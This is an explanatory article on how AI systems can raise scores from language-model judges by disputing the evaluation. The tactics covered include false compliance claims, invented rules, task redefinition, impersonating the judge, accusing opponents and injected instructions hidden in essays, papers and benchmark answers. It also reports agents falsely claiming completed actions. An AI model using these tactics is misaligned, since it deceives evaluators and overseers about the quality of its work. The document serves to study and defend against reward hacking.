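# How AI systems win by disputing the evaluation instead of answering the question

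## How judged evaluation works, and what it means to dispute it

Developers train and test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by scoring the text the models write. When the right answer is a number, or a piece of code that either passes its tests or doesn't, an ordinary program can do the scoring. For an essay or a piece of health advice there is no such program, so a second language model usually reads the text and scores it. That second model is the judge. (A person can do the job too, at much greater cost.)

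A judge has only the text to go on, so a model can raise its score in two ways. It can answer the question better, or it can make claims about the grading, such as that its response meets the criteria, that some rule forbids the question, or that a competitor cheated. Some models have learned the second method so thoroughly that they get high scores for responses that contain no answer.

### Why the scoring falls to a judge

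Verma's handbook for practitioners, *What Broke & Why* (2026), sorts the later training of a language model into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses. In preference tuning, it learns from a judge that is itself a trained model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the responses, for instance by running a unit test or looking for an exact match with a known answer. (Reinforcement learning means, roughly, that the model produces responses, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the kinds that scored well.) Checking by program is attractive because the result is hard to dispute.

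Most requests to a chatbot don't come with a unit test, though. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of language models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They point out that for open-ended questions with no reference answer, a rule-based grader is extremely hard to write, and older metrics that count overlapping words don't help. They found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. That figure is for ordinary chatbot answers, from models that nobody had trained against the judge.

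Developers now commonly train models to score well with the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use "non-verifiable" for tasks where nothing can check the output directly, and note that the reward for these tasks still comes mainly from human or AI feedback. The judge's score then affects what the next version of the model writes, as well as how finished models rank.

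### What the judge receives

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the set of responses under evaluation, C is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps some worked examples) and R is the result. The notation separates X from C, but the software usually combines them in one prompt. A typical template, such as the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), first tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, then gives the question and the response under separate labels, and ends with the format for the score. The developer's code inserts the response into the template, and the judge reads it all as one piece of text.

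The criteria often come as a rubric, a written list with a weight on each item. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example for the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature. An answer earns 10 points for saying that temperature affects the pH of pure water, which can therefore differ from 7. It earns 9 for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and 4 for noting that a pH value should be reported with the temperature at which it was measured. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the score is the total weight of the criteria marked true, divided by the total of the positive weights. (Some rubrics also have negative weights, for faults.) If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer that met the first two would score 19/23, or about 0.83. In this training set-up, the judge returned only the true or false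 marks, without explanation, so it never had to point to the passage that earned the credit.

Pasting everything into one input makes a judge vulnerable to manipulation. The crudest form is prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model as a judge to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. David C attributes this to language models having no separate channels for instructions and data. They predict the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. Developers can mark the untrusted part or train the model to give it less authority, but these measures add a distinction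 that the underlying technology doesn't have, and David C thinks the problem may never go away entirely.

A response can mislead a judge even if it contains no instructions. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as right. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging had misled it. Supplying a reference solution cut the failures to 3 of 20.

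The two main methods are pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one response alone, and pairwise judging, in which it picks the better of two. Liu and colleagues' pointwise judge gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9. Single scores can miss small differences, as Zheng and colleagues observe, and they tend to shift if the judge model changes. Pairwise judging takes more computation, because eight responses need only eight pointwise scores but make 28 pairs. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long. Pairwise judging also lets a response win by discussing the grading in a way that makes the other response look worse.

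### Claims about the question, moves about the grading

Call the model in training the policy. What it writes for the judge falls into two classes, and the water question shows the difference.

Suppose the policy writes that the pH of pure water falls from 7.0 at 25 °C to about 6.1 at 100 °C, because water absorbs heat when it splits into ions and so splits more at higher temperatures, and that the water stays neutral. These are object-level claims, or statements about the question itself, and a chemist could check them. Now suppose the policy instead writes only that its response explains how pH varies with temperature, supplies the chemical cause and reports every value with its temperature. The response contains no values and no cause. Every sentence in it is a procedural move, text meant to get a better verdict by addressing the criteria, the wording of the task, the judge or an opponent's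 conduct. A chemist couldn't check these sentences from knowledge of water alone and would have to compare the response with the rubric.

A procedural move need not be false. The first answer could have ended with a perfectly true remark that it had covered the cause, and sometimes an objection to the question or the criteria is simply correct. What makes a sentence procedural is its subject. Six kinds come up again and again, here with invented illustrations from the water question:

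| Move | What the response contains | What happens if the judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance claim | A statement that the chemical cause is included, when it isn't | The response gets credit for missing content |
| Invented rule | A made-up policy against chemistry questions, and a refusal based on it | The refusal counts as correct behaviour |
| Task redefinition | A restatement of the request as one for a short definition of pH | A partial answer looks complete |
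| Speaking for the judge | A passage written as if the judge had already approved the answer | The judge carries on from a verdict it never reached |
| Accusing an opponent of misconduct | A charge that the rival answer misquoted the question | The rival loses credit |
| Instruction to the judge | A line telling the judge which verdict to give | The judge obeys text it was supposed to grade |

Trained models have produced all six, often several at once. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained combined made-up rules with praise for their own responses, text imitating the end of the response and, against a pairwise judge, extra requirements passed off as the user's. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), models trained on maths problems impersonated the judge and falsely accused an opponent of misreading the question. They also declared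 the problem flawed, a move that is hard to classify. It is procedural because it addresses the wording of the task, but only someone who works through the problem can tell whether the claim is true.

### The border with style

All of these moves are forms of reward hacking when they work, because the policy raises its score in a way the score's designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as a gap between the true objective developers care about and the proxy reward they can compute. Hacking happens when training shifts the policy toward outputs with a high proxy reward and a lower true value. The survey separates "feature-level" exploitation, such as padding and formatting, from "evaluator-level" exploitation, which manipulates the judge.

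Padding is the classic feature-level case. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original, adding no information. Two early judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. More recent results vary a good deal with the judge and the test. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that Llama 3.3-70B and two Gemini 2.5 models still favoured longer answers, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on one benchmark, but warns against generalising from a single rubric and a single way of measuring length.

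Formatting looks like the bigger problem. Soumik showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a subsample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. This suggests that readability explains only a small part of the preference.

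Procedural moves, such as compliance claims and accusations, dispute the evaluation. They can be true or false, and a judge can get them wrong, whereas a stylistic choice such as using bullet points makes no claim about the grading. Style and procedural moves often appear together. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the debater assigned to criticise answers combined the two by writing false accusations in capital letters.

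The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can strip the formatting from every response before judging, or adjust for length afterwards, and lose little. But deleting every sentence about the question's wording or the criteria would remove correct objections along with bogus ones.

### How training finds the moves

Ordinary training can teach a policy to dispute its evaluation even if the policy isn't trying to fool its judge, though some policies may be. A short calculation shows how training can do this.

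A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question the policy produces a group of responses, and the judge scores every one. The training code then converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores in the group spread. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, regardless of what it contributed.

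For example, a judge might score eight responses to one question, the group size Liu and colleagues used. Seven are about equally good and score 5. The eighth is no better, but it ends with a sentence asserting that it meets all the criteria, and the judge gives it a 7.

- The mean is (7 × 5 + 7) ÷ 8 = 5.25.
- Seven scores lie 0.25 below the mean and one lies 1.75 above it. The average squared distance is (7 × 0.0625 + 3.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.4375, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.66.
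- The response with the claim gets an advantage of 1.75 ÷ 0.66, or about 2.65.
- Each of the others gets −0.25 ÷ 0.66, or about −0.38.

So the policy becomes more likely to write the eighth response, closing sentence included, and slightly less likely to write the other seven.

The size of the bonus makes no difference. If the claim had lifted the score from 5 to 5.1, the standard deviation would have shrunk in proportion and the advantage would still be 2.65. When one response scores above seven equal ones, its advantage is always the square root of 7. Such fractional gains can occur because Liu and colleagues rewarded the policy with the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, so a claim that made a 6 slightly more likely would raise the reward. In a real group, the other seven scores would vary too, and the noise would often hide a gain of a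 tenth of a point, but a steady bonus would remain after the noise averaged out over thousands of groups.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also criticises the division, but because it gives some questions more weight than others depending on how much their scores vary. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works out the effect for pass-or-fail rewards. With one odd response in a group of eight, leaving out the division makes the advantage nearly three times smaller. Leaving it out would help somewhat here too, since a tenth-of-a-point difference in score would then produce a push of only a tenth of a point. But the push would have the same sign, so the claim would still spread, though more slowly.

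Every part of a response also receives the same credit. The chemistry in the eighth response gets the same 2.65 as the closing sentence, so a single group can't show which of them earned the points. Across many groups, similar chemistry appears in both high-scoring and low-scoring responses, so its advantages roughly cancel, while the closing sentence keeps appearing in high-scoring ones. The calculation never uses the truth of the claim or the policy's reason for writing it. The Fudan University survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues argues that policies under this sort of pressure come to treat the judge as an object to game, separate from the task. That may well happen in capable models, but the calculation would reinforce the closing sentence either way.

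Training can reinforce the claim only if the policy already writes it occasionally. As reinforcement makes the claim more common, training begins to suppress plain answers that lack it. If seven of eight responses include the claim and score 7, and the one without it scores 5, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. If all eight include the claim and score the same, every advantage is zero, so training on those scores does nothing to remove it.

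## Experiments that keep the work fixed and change what is said about it

Training can reinforce a claim about the grading only if judges give higher scores for it. To test whether they do, researchers keep a piece of work the same and change only the words that describe it or argue for it. The work deserves the same verdict each time, so any difference must come from the words or from the judge's inconsistency, which a careful experiment also measures.

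### Persuasive sentences in wrong maths solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes to math questions from six benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college level. Fourteen judge models (four from OpenAI and ten open models from the Llama and Qwen families) scored each solution from 0 to 5, returning only a number, and then scored it again with a persuasive sentence added.

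The wrong solutions scored quite well even without help. GPT-4o's average ranged from 2.58 to 3.29, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-3.5's from 3.88 to 4.40. The judge's instructions included clarity and completeness as criteria alongside correctness, so a clearly written wrong solution could earn a good deal of credit.

Hwang and colleagues tried seven strategies and analysed four of the judges most closely, which gives 24 combinations of judge and benchmark per strategy:

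| Strategy | Content of the added sentence | Combinations in which the score rose | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | A request for credit in return for effort | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | A claim that approval fits the judge's role | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | A claim that an expert has checked the solution | 18 | +1.5% |
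| Flattery | Praise for the judge's insight | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | A claim that most people agree | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | An admission of flaws, with a plea of hardship | 7 | −1.0% |

The last column averages all the changes in their results, whereas Hwang and colleagues average only the combinations in which the score rose. Their method gives 3.55% for consistency and makes even pity look mildly effective, at 0.89%. They also count any rise as a success, however small. A sentence with no effect would then succeed about 12 times in 24, so the majority and pity appeals did no better than chance. Pity may have failed because the sentence concedes that the solution has faults.

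The effects are small. A 3.2% rise on a score of 3.5 is about a tenth of a point. The largest rise among these four judges was 8%, when the consistency sentence raised the average score GPT-3.5 gave on competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. An effect of that size would hardly matter in a single grading, but it could matter in training, where even a steady bonus that small can lead a model to use the sentence more often.

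The paper's conclusion that none of its judges is robust is too strong for GPT-4o. The average score GPT-4o gave fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of strategy and benchmark, and the majority appeal lowered it on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%. GPT-4o seems to have marked solutions down for some of these appeals, though the reciprocity sentence still raised its scores on five benchmarks. Larger models were not reliably harder to sway. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was swayed more often than the 8-billion one.

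Two strategies combined raised scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, consistency alone raised scores on one set of arithmetic word problems by 2.6% and identity alone by 1.4%, but together they raised them by 10.6%. That was the largest effect among the ten best of 21 possible pairs, so a typical pair would have done less.

Pairwise judging was vulnerable too. The same judge compared two solutions, A and B, to each of 100 questions, in both orders. Without persuasion, A won 36% of the comparisons and B won 41%, with 23% tied. Adding a consistency sentence to A put it ahead, 42% to 40.5%. B's share fell by only half a point, so on balance most of A's gain came from comparisons the judge had previously called ties. Authority and identity sentences also put A ahead.

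Hwang and colleagues tested two defences, both on this one judge and one benchmark. An instruction to ignore persuasion weakened the consistency and pity sentences but did little against identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to make matters worse, because the persuasive language found its way into the judge's justification. (Reasoning about someone else's solution is different from solving the problem first, which at least gives the judge an answer to compare.)

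### Web agents with rewritten reasoning

A maths solution is all on the page, but a judge has to work out what happened when it evaluates an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser. Each step in the record of a run, or trajectory, contains an observation (usually a screenshot), the agent's stated reasoning, and its action. The judge reads the whole record and decides whether the agent succeeded.

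The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the agent's reasoning in five ways and left every observation and action unchanged. They used 800 trajectories from 659 tasks and nine judges that can read images. Two of the rewrites changed the style, making the reasoning sound either more confident or more reflective. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming the website for problems that never occurred, or reinterpreting the task so that whatever the agent had done seemed to be what the user wanted.

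According to the abstract, the rewriting raised false positive rates, the share of failed runs that a judge passes, "by up to 90%". This is a relative increase. GPT-4o passed 29.2% of failed runs when it read the original reasoning. When the reasoning was rewritten to claim invented progress, the rate rose by 27.3 points to about 56.5%, a relative increase of 93.8%. That is a serious failure, but relative figures can mislead when a judge passes few failed runs to begin with. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose by 117% when the reasoning blamed the website, but this was an increase of 7.5 points from a starting rate of 6.4%.

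One task was to find a hotel package in the Japanese town of Beppu, with check-in on 30 March. The agent clicked on 31 March. In its original reasoning at that step, the agent wrote that it needed to select 30 March, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly failed the run over the wrong date. In the rewritten version, the agent claimed that it had selected 30 March and that the site had confirmed it. Gemini passed the run, although the click on 31 March was still in the record.

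Invented progress was the most effective kind of rewriting. It added 20 to 30 points to the false positive rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a smaller open model, while a confident style typically added 5 to 10 and a reflective style added even less. The researchers attribute this to judges' tendency to accept plain statements of fact in the reasoning. A confident tone adds no factual claim, so the judge still has to find evidence that the agent set the right date. A false report that the date is set appears to provide that evidence, and the judge can catch it only by checking the actions and screenshots.

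Rewriting also removes candid admissions of failure. In another run, an agent looking for cruises through the Suez Canal noted on page after page that it had found nothing relevant. The rewritten version reinterpreted the task and described the same clicks as a systematic process of elimination, and the judge accepted the failure to find a cruise as a successful finding that there were none. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from losing the admissions rather than from the false claims that replaced them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

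Trouble reading images explains only part of the effect. When GPT-4o worked from text captions instead of screenshots, made-up claims of progress still raised its false positive rate by 17.5 points.

Warning the judges to rely on the actions and screenshots, and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly, helped somewhat. The warning cut GPT-4o's increase under invented progress from 27 points to 18, and the increases for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 from 7.5 points to 3. For Pixtral 12B, another small open model, the increase fell only from 36 points to 32. Giving the judge a list of key points to check had less consistent effects.

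Adding computation helped less. With GPT-4o, taking a majority vote over 32 judgements instead of 4 reduced the increase from about 93% to 84%. The text gives these figures as percentage points, but a rate that starts at 29% can't rise by 93 points, so they must be relative. In points, the increase fell from roughly 27 to 25. Extra reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 more, reducing its increase from about 36% to 22% when its thinking budget went from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

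Judges with stronger defences also rejected more runs that had really succeeded, often 10 to 20 points more. Deleting the agent's reasoning altogether removes the opportunity for manipulation, but it lowered o4-mini's recall, the share of successful runs that it passes, by about 13 points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that the defences mostly made judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from fake, and the results support that.

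### When the agent's own message made no difference

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) ran a larger and better controlled test with real messages and found no effect. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent submits a patch (a set of changes to the code) to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and the project's tests determine whether the patch works. Li's judges saw the problem and the patch, but not the test results.

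Li took patches from 21 agents on 100 problems and had each judge assess every patch three times: alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message by the same agent about a different problem. The unrelated message served as a placebo, to test whether extra text of any kind made judges lenient.

About 820 of the patches had failed their tests. Adding the agent's own message changed the rate at which judges accepted these patches by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and the upper ends of the 95% intervals lie between 1 and 3.5 points. The placebo had no detectable effect either.

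A smaller experiment in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) did the reverse. It used customer-service runs in which the agent had failed and admitted it. GPT-4o rewrote the last message of each run as a confident report of success, but the tool calls, which record what the agent did, stayed the same. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then served as judges, and each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%).

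The two results are compatible. Li added a genuine message to a patch that already contained all the work. Advani replaced an honest admission of failure, probably the plainest evidence in the transcript, with a false claim. Judges may be much easier to mislead when a claim replaces evidence than when it is added to it. Advani's test can't settle this, because it had only 45 cases and no version that removed the admission without adding the false claim.

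Li's design also shows why controls matter. When the judges saw the same patch again with no message, they repeated their earlier verdict only 88% to 92% of the time, so some verdicts would have flipped whatever Li added. Controls matter even more in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026). Mohammadi put faults into correct customer-support runs and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, yet the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the runs containing them. It can't have detected these faults, because it saw exactly the same text for the clean versions. Subtracting the rate at which it flagged the clean versions gives zero.

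The maths experiment lacks a comparison of this kind because Hwang and colleagues added persuasion only to wrong solutions. Their results would be the same whether a persuasive sentence made the judge worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones or raised every score equally. A policy in training would benefit from either effect, but the difference matters a great deal to someone using the judge to rank finished models.

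### A fixed judge whose errors follow the agent

The closing messages may have had so little effect because the patches were persuasive enough without them. Across 35 agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted a median of about 66% of failed patches, while GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%.

Judges were more lenient toward failed patches from stronger agents. Comparing failed patches for the same problem, Li found that judges accepted those from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. The correlation between an agent's real success rate and this leniency averaged 0.82, and it was 0.94 in a second group of eight agents working on the same problems. Li also found that, for code, judges were less easily fooled on problems that many other agents had solved. This is indirect evidence against the explanation that a good agent's failures are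 near misses and so look more like solutions.

This makes it risky to use a fixed judge to compare an old version of an agent with a new one. Let p be the agent's true success rate, T the share of its good patches that the judge accepts, and F the share of its bad ones. The judge then accepts a share

q = F + (T − F) × p

of all the patches. If T and F are known from labelled examples, a standard correction recovers the true rate as p = (q − F) ÷ (T − F).

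Suppose the old version succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its good patches and 60% of its bad ones. Its pass rate is 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.60, or 78%. The new version also succeeds 60% of the time, but its failures look more convincing, and the judge accepts 66% of them. Its pass rate is 0.66 + 0.24 × 0.60, or 80.4%, an apparent gain of 2.4 points. Correcting that figure with the old version's error rates gives (0.804 − 0.60) ÷ 0.30, or 68%. The correction turns a false gain of 2.4 points into one of 8 because it divides the error by 0.30.

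Li found the same thing on real data. Correcting verdicts with the old version's error rates increased the error in 59 of 60 comparisons and raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5. Uncorrected verdicts could also mislead. One update to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate on the tests by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6.

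On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Sol reversed the ranking of two agents when it acted as judge. A check of the final database state showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on the retail tasks about 9 points more often than GPT-4o, but GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points. The agents' written policy forbade using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o did it 0.5 times. Nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's rejections of successful Claude conversations cited this rule, and none of its rejections of successful GPT-4o conversations did. The database check didn't test for the rule, but Li had told the judge to enforce the policy, so the judge was applying a different definition of success and wasn't necessarily wrong.

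### Which of these are procedural moves

Several of the edits dispute the evaluation, and others are ordinary persuasion. The consistency sentence is clearly procedural and comes close to speaking for the judge, since it attributes to the judge verdicts that the judge never gave. The identity sentence is also procedural, because it is about the judge's role. Flattery and reciprocity address the judge too, but they are familiar forms of persuasion and contain little about how to grade. The authority sentence is a compliance claim that relies on an expert's word that the solution is right. The appeal to pity is ordinary persuasion, and the appeal to the majority mostly is too.

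Three of the four strategies that raised maths scores most (consistency, identity and authority) made a claim about the evaluation or its result, while the plainest emotional appeal lowered scores. Seven strategies with small effects are too few to establish a general rule, but the web experiment suggests the same pattern. Invented progress had the largest effect in that experiment, and changes of tone had the smallest. Invented progress becomes a compliance claim whenever the agent says it has met a requirement. Reinterpreting the task is the same strategy as task redefinition, but blaming a slow website is a false statement about the world, used as an excuse.

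Program comments can contain the same moves without changing what the program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tests judges with comments that declare the code correct (compliance claims) and comments that misdescribe the task (a form of task redefinition). It also tests comments that present the author as an expert or a beginner, which is ordinary persuasion.

### What models do without an editor

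In the maths and web experiments, someone other than the candidate wrote the manipulative text. The experiments therefore measure how a judge responds to that text, but not whether a model would write it. *Gaming the Judge* explicitly sets aside why an agent might do so. There is also no reason to think that training would find the same five templates a researcher wrote. A policy that gets thousands of attempts against one judge might discover much stronger manipulation, or manipulation that works only on that judge.

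The web experiment first compared two browser agents built on the same model, one told to report difficulties plainly and the other to sound confident. Over 50 tasks the two had nearly the same true success rate, but the judges overstated the confident agent's success by about 20 points. Because an instruction about tone can also change what an agent does, this design did not guarantee that the work stayed fixed, so later tests used rewritten versions of finished runs.

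Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models, in which nobody asked the agents to mislead. In 45% to 48% of failed airline and retail tasks, the agent told the customer it had completed an action that it hadn't. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, but one domain isn't enough to establish that checking was the reason.

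Judges were poor at spotting these cases. Advani scored each judge by the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best of the five judges reached 0.64 with the closing message deleted, up from 0.58 with it left in. Deleting the message helped four of the five judges, mostly by very little, so its false claim was only part of what misled them.

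An agent that tells a customer a refund has gone through may just be mistaken about what it did. Nothing in Advani's data suggests that the models said this to win over a judge. To find out whether a judge's rewards can teach a model to make such claims, someone has to train a model against a judge and read what it writes.

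## Instructions to the judge hidden in essays, papers and benchmark answers

A prompt injection tells the judge what verdict to give, whereas the persuasive sentences and rewritten reasoning in those experiments gave it false grounds for a better one. Simple injections fail on many recent judges but often work on older and smaller ones. Some academics have hidden such instructions in their own papers, hoping that a reviewer would leave the reading to a chatbot.

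### Why a judge may obey the text it is grading

A teacher who finds a line in an essay asking for full marks knows that it has no authority, because the student wrote it, not the exam board. An AI judge reads the marking scheme and the essay in a single prompt, and has to infer who wrote which part from the content and any labels. Developers also train chat models to carry out requests, and a request inside a submission looks much like any other. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to label a sentence with a single word. The sentence contains a request for a poem, and models often write the poem instead of giving the label.

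A formula from Al Masoud and colleagues makes the problem easier to see. The judge picks the verdict

ŷ = argmax S(y | x, C)

where x is the submission, C is the context, and S is the score the model gives each possible verdict y. ("Argmax" means the y for which S is highest.) The submission ought to affect S only as evidence of its own quality, but nothing in the formula enforces that. If x contains a demand for the top mark, and the model has learned that demands usually get what they ask for, then S rises for the top mark however poor the work is.

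### The 2023 experiments

Lermen and Kvapil (2023) ran an early test of this weakness in *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability*. Using OpenAI Evals, a public collection of tests in which one model answers and another grades, they added text addressed to the grader.

The first test had ten prompts about fruit, half asking for jokes and half for plain information, and the judge rated how funny each answer was from 1 to 5. Repeated demands for the top mark raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average from 2.9 to 4.1. They did not raise GPT-4's average, which went from 2.1 to 2.0, and GPT-4 wrote in one justification that the demand wasn't part of the joke. A less direct passage imitated the end of the grading and then asked a trivial new question whose answer was the desired mark. With this passage, GPT-3.5-turbo's average rose to 4.5, and GPT-4 gave all ten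 answers a 5.

In the second test, a model wrote 24 deceptive plans and a copy of the same model rated how deceptive they were, so here the manipulation aimed for a low score:

| Text added to the plan | GPT-3.5-turbo's average | GPT-4's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 2.92 |
| A direct request for the lowest mark | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| A claim that the plan doesn't count as deceptive | 2.92 | 3.29 |
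| An imitation of the end of the grading, with a new question | 2.63 | 1.33 |

With only 24 plans, the smaller differences may be noise. Lermen and Kvapil point out that including a message to the grader is deceptive, so a judge could reasonably raise the score for it. Neither point easily explains GPT-4's drop to 1.33.

The third test used a better-defended judge, whose prompt put clear markers around the submission. The task was to combine four numbers into an expression with a given value. Lermen and Kvapil told the tested model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to output a passage that copied the closing marker, continued in what looked like the judge's own voice, and then presented a much easier problem with its solution. The model's score rose from 8 to 14 out of 15, although none of those 14 submissions solved the real problem. The model failed once, when it declined to reproduce the passage. So the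 markers didn't protect this judge against text that forged them. Lermen and Kvapil didn't repeat the test on GPT-4.

Lermen and Kvapil also sketched how hidden instructions might undermine OpenAI's method for explaining a network's inner workings. In that method, one model writes an explanation of what a neuron responds to, a second model uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activity, and the explanation is scored by how well the prediction matches the real activity. An explanation of a neuron that responds to deception could name a harmless topic instead, yet still score well by including an instruction that tells the second model what to predict. They demonstrated only the prediction step, using a simple hand-made example.

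People wrote the injections in all of these tests. Lermen and Kvapil's greatest fear was that future systems would add similar text "out of their own volition". A policy in training and a working coding agent have since done something close to that.

### A benchmark with no markers at all

Some benchmarks lacked even the markers that Lermen and Kvapil got around. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to search benchmarks for ways to score well without doing the tasks. They audited ten benchmarks, including WebArena, which has 812 tasks for agents that use websites. In two of WebArena's scoring methods, a judge model reads the agent's final answer and decides whether it is right. WebArena's code pasted that answer into the judge's prompt with nothing separating it from the rubric. An agent could therefore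 write grading instructions as its answer, and they would have to work only once, because a single call to the judge decides the task.

The fix takes a few lines of code. BenchJack's checklist recommends putting clear markers around the agent's text and removing or escaping anything in it that resembles an instruction. Escaping means altering special characters so that the text can't pass for a marker, and it would have stopped the forged marker in 2023. The checklist also recommends making the judge reply in a fixed format, having it assess specific claims extracted from the record, and checking its scores against simple rules where possible.

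In their audit, Wang and colleagues rated prompt injection of judges among the less severe of eight classes of flaw, and they listed other flaws as the major ones in all ten benchmarks. For WebArena, these were leaked answers and careless text matching. Wang and colleagues showed that the vulnerability to prompt injection existed, but they didn't measure how often an injection would work on a current judge.

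### The Wharton study of hidden instructions in graded papers

The most thorough test on recent judges is *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers had models grade 144 papers with and without hidden instructions. Half were student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science from a University of Michigan collection. The other half were much longer professional research papers, drawn at random from the 10,000 most popular on SSRN, an online repository.

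The rubric gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on five criteria: clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and quality of writing. Wanjura and colleagues anchored the scale so that ordinary papers scored near the middle of the 0 to 10 range, because inflation is hard to detect in a paper that already scores 9.

The study compared two injections. The concise one was a single sentence telling the judge to disregard its instructions and award full points. The verbose one was a long paragraph that claimed total authority over everything before it, demanded a perfect score on every criterion, and told the judge not to mention the message. Each injection appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper, giving six conditions plus a control with no injection. Every judge graded every paper ten times in each condition, for 1,440 gradings per condition.

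The judges were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 in two settings (with no reasoning and with a little), and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. In most conditions the injections did little or nothing:

| Judge | Effect on scores | Conditions that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero | Verbose at the end, with a rise too small to matter |
| GPT-5.2, both settings | Small in some conditions, near zero in the rest | None of practical importance |
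| Gemini 3 Pro | More than 10 percentage points at worst | Verbose at the beginning or middle of the long research papers |
| GPT-4o mini | Nearly 20 points on average | Verbose in any position, most of all at the end, and concise at the end |

Injections raised the scores given by the three frontier models by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of 10. Scores from Claude and GPT-5.2 hardly changed, but a verbose injection near the start of a long paper could raise Gemini's score by a full mark. GPT-4o mini's scores rose by almost two marks on average.

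Verbose injections had more than twice the effect of concise ones on the frontier models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. The verbose paragraph differed from the concise sentence in its length, its claim of authority and its detailed demands, so it isn't clear which of these caused the larger effect. There was also no placebo, such as an unrelated paragraph of the same length. A placebo would help in interpreting Gemini's scores, but it matters little for Claude, whose scores didn't change.

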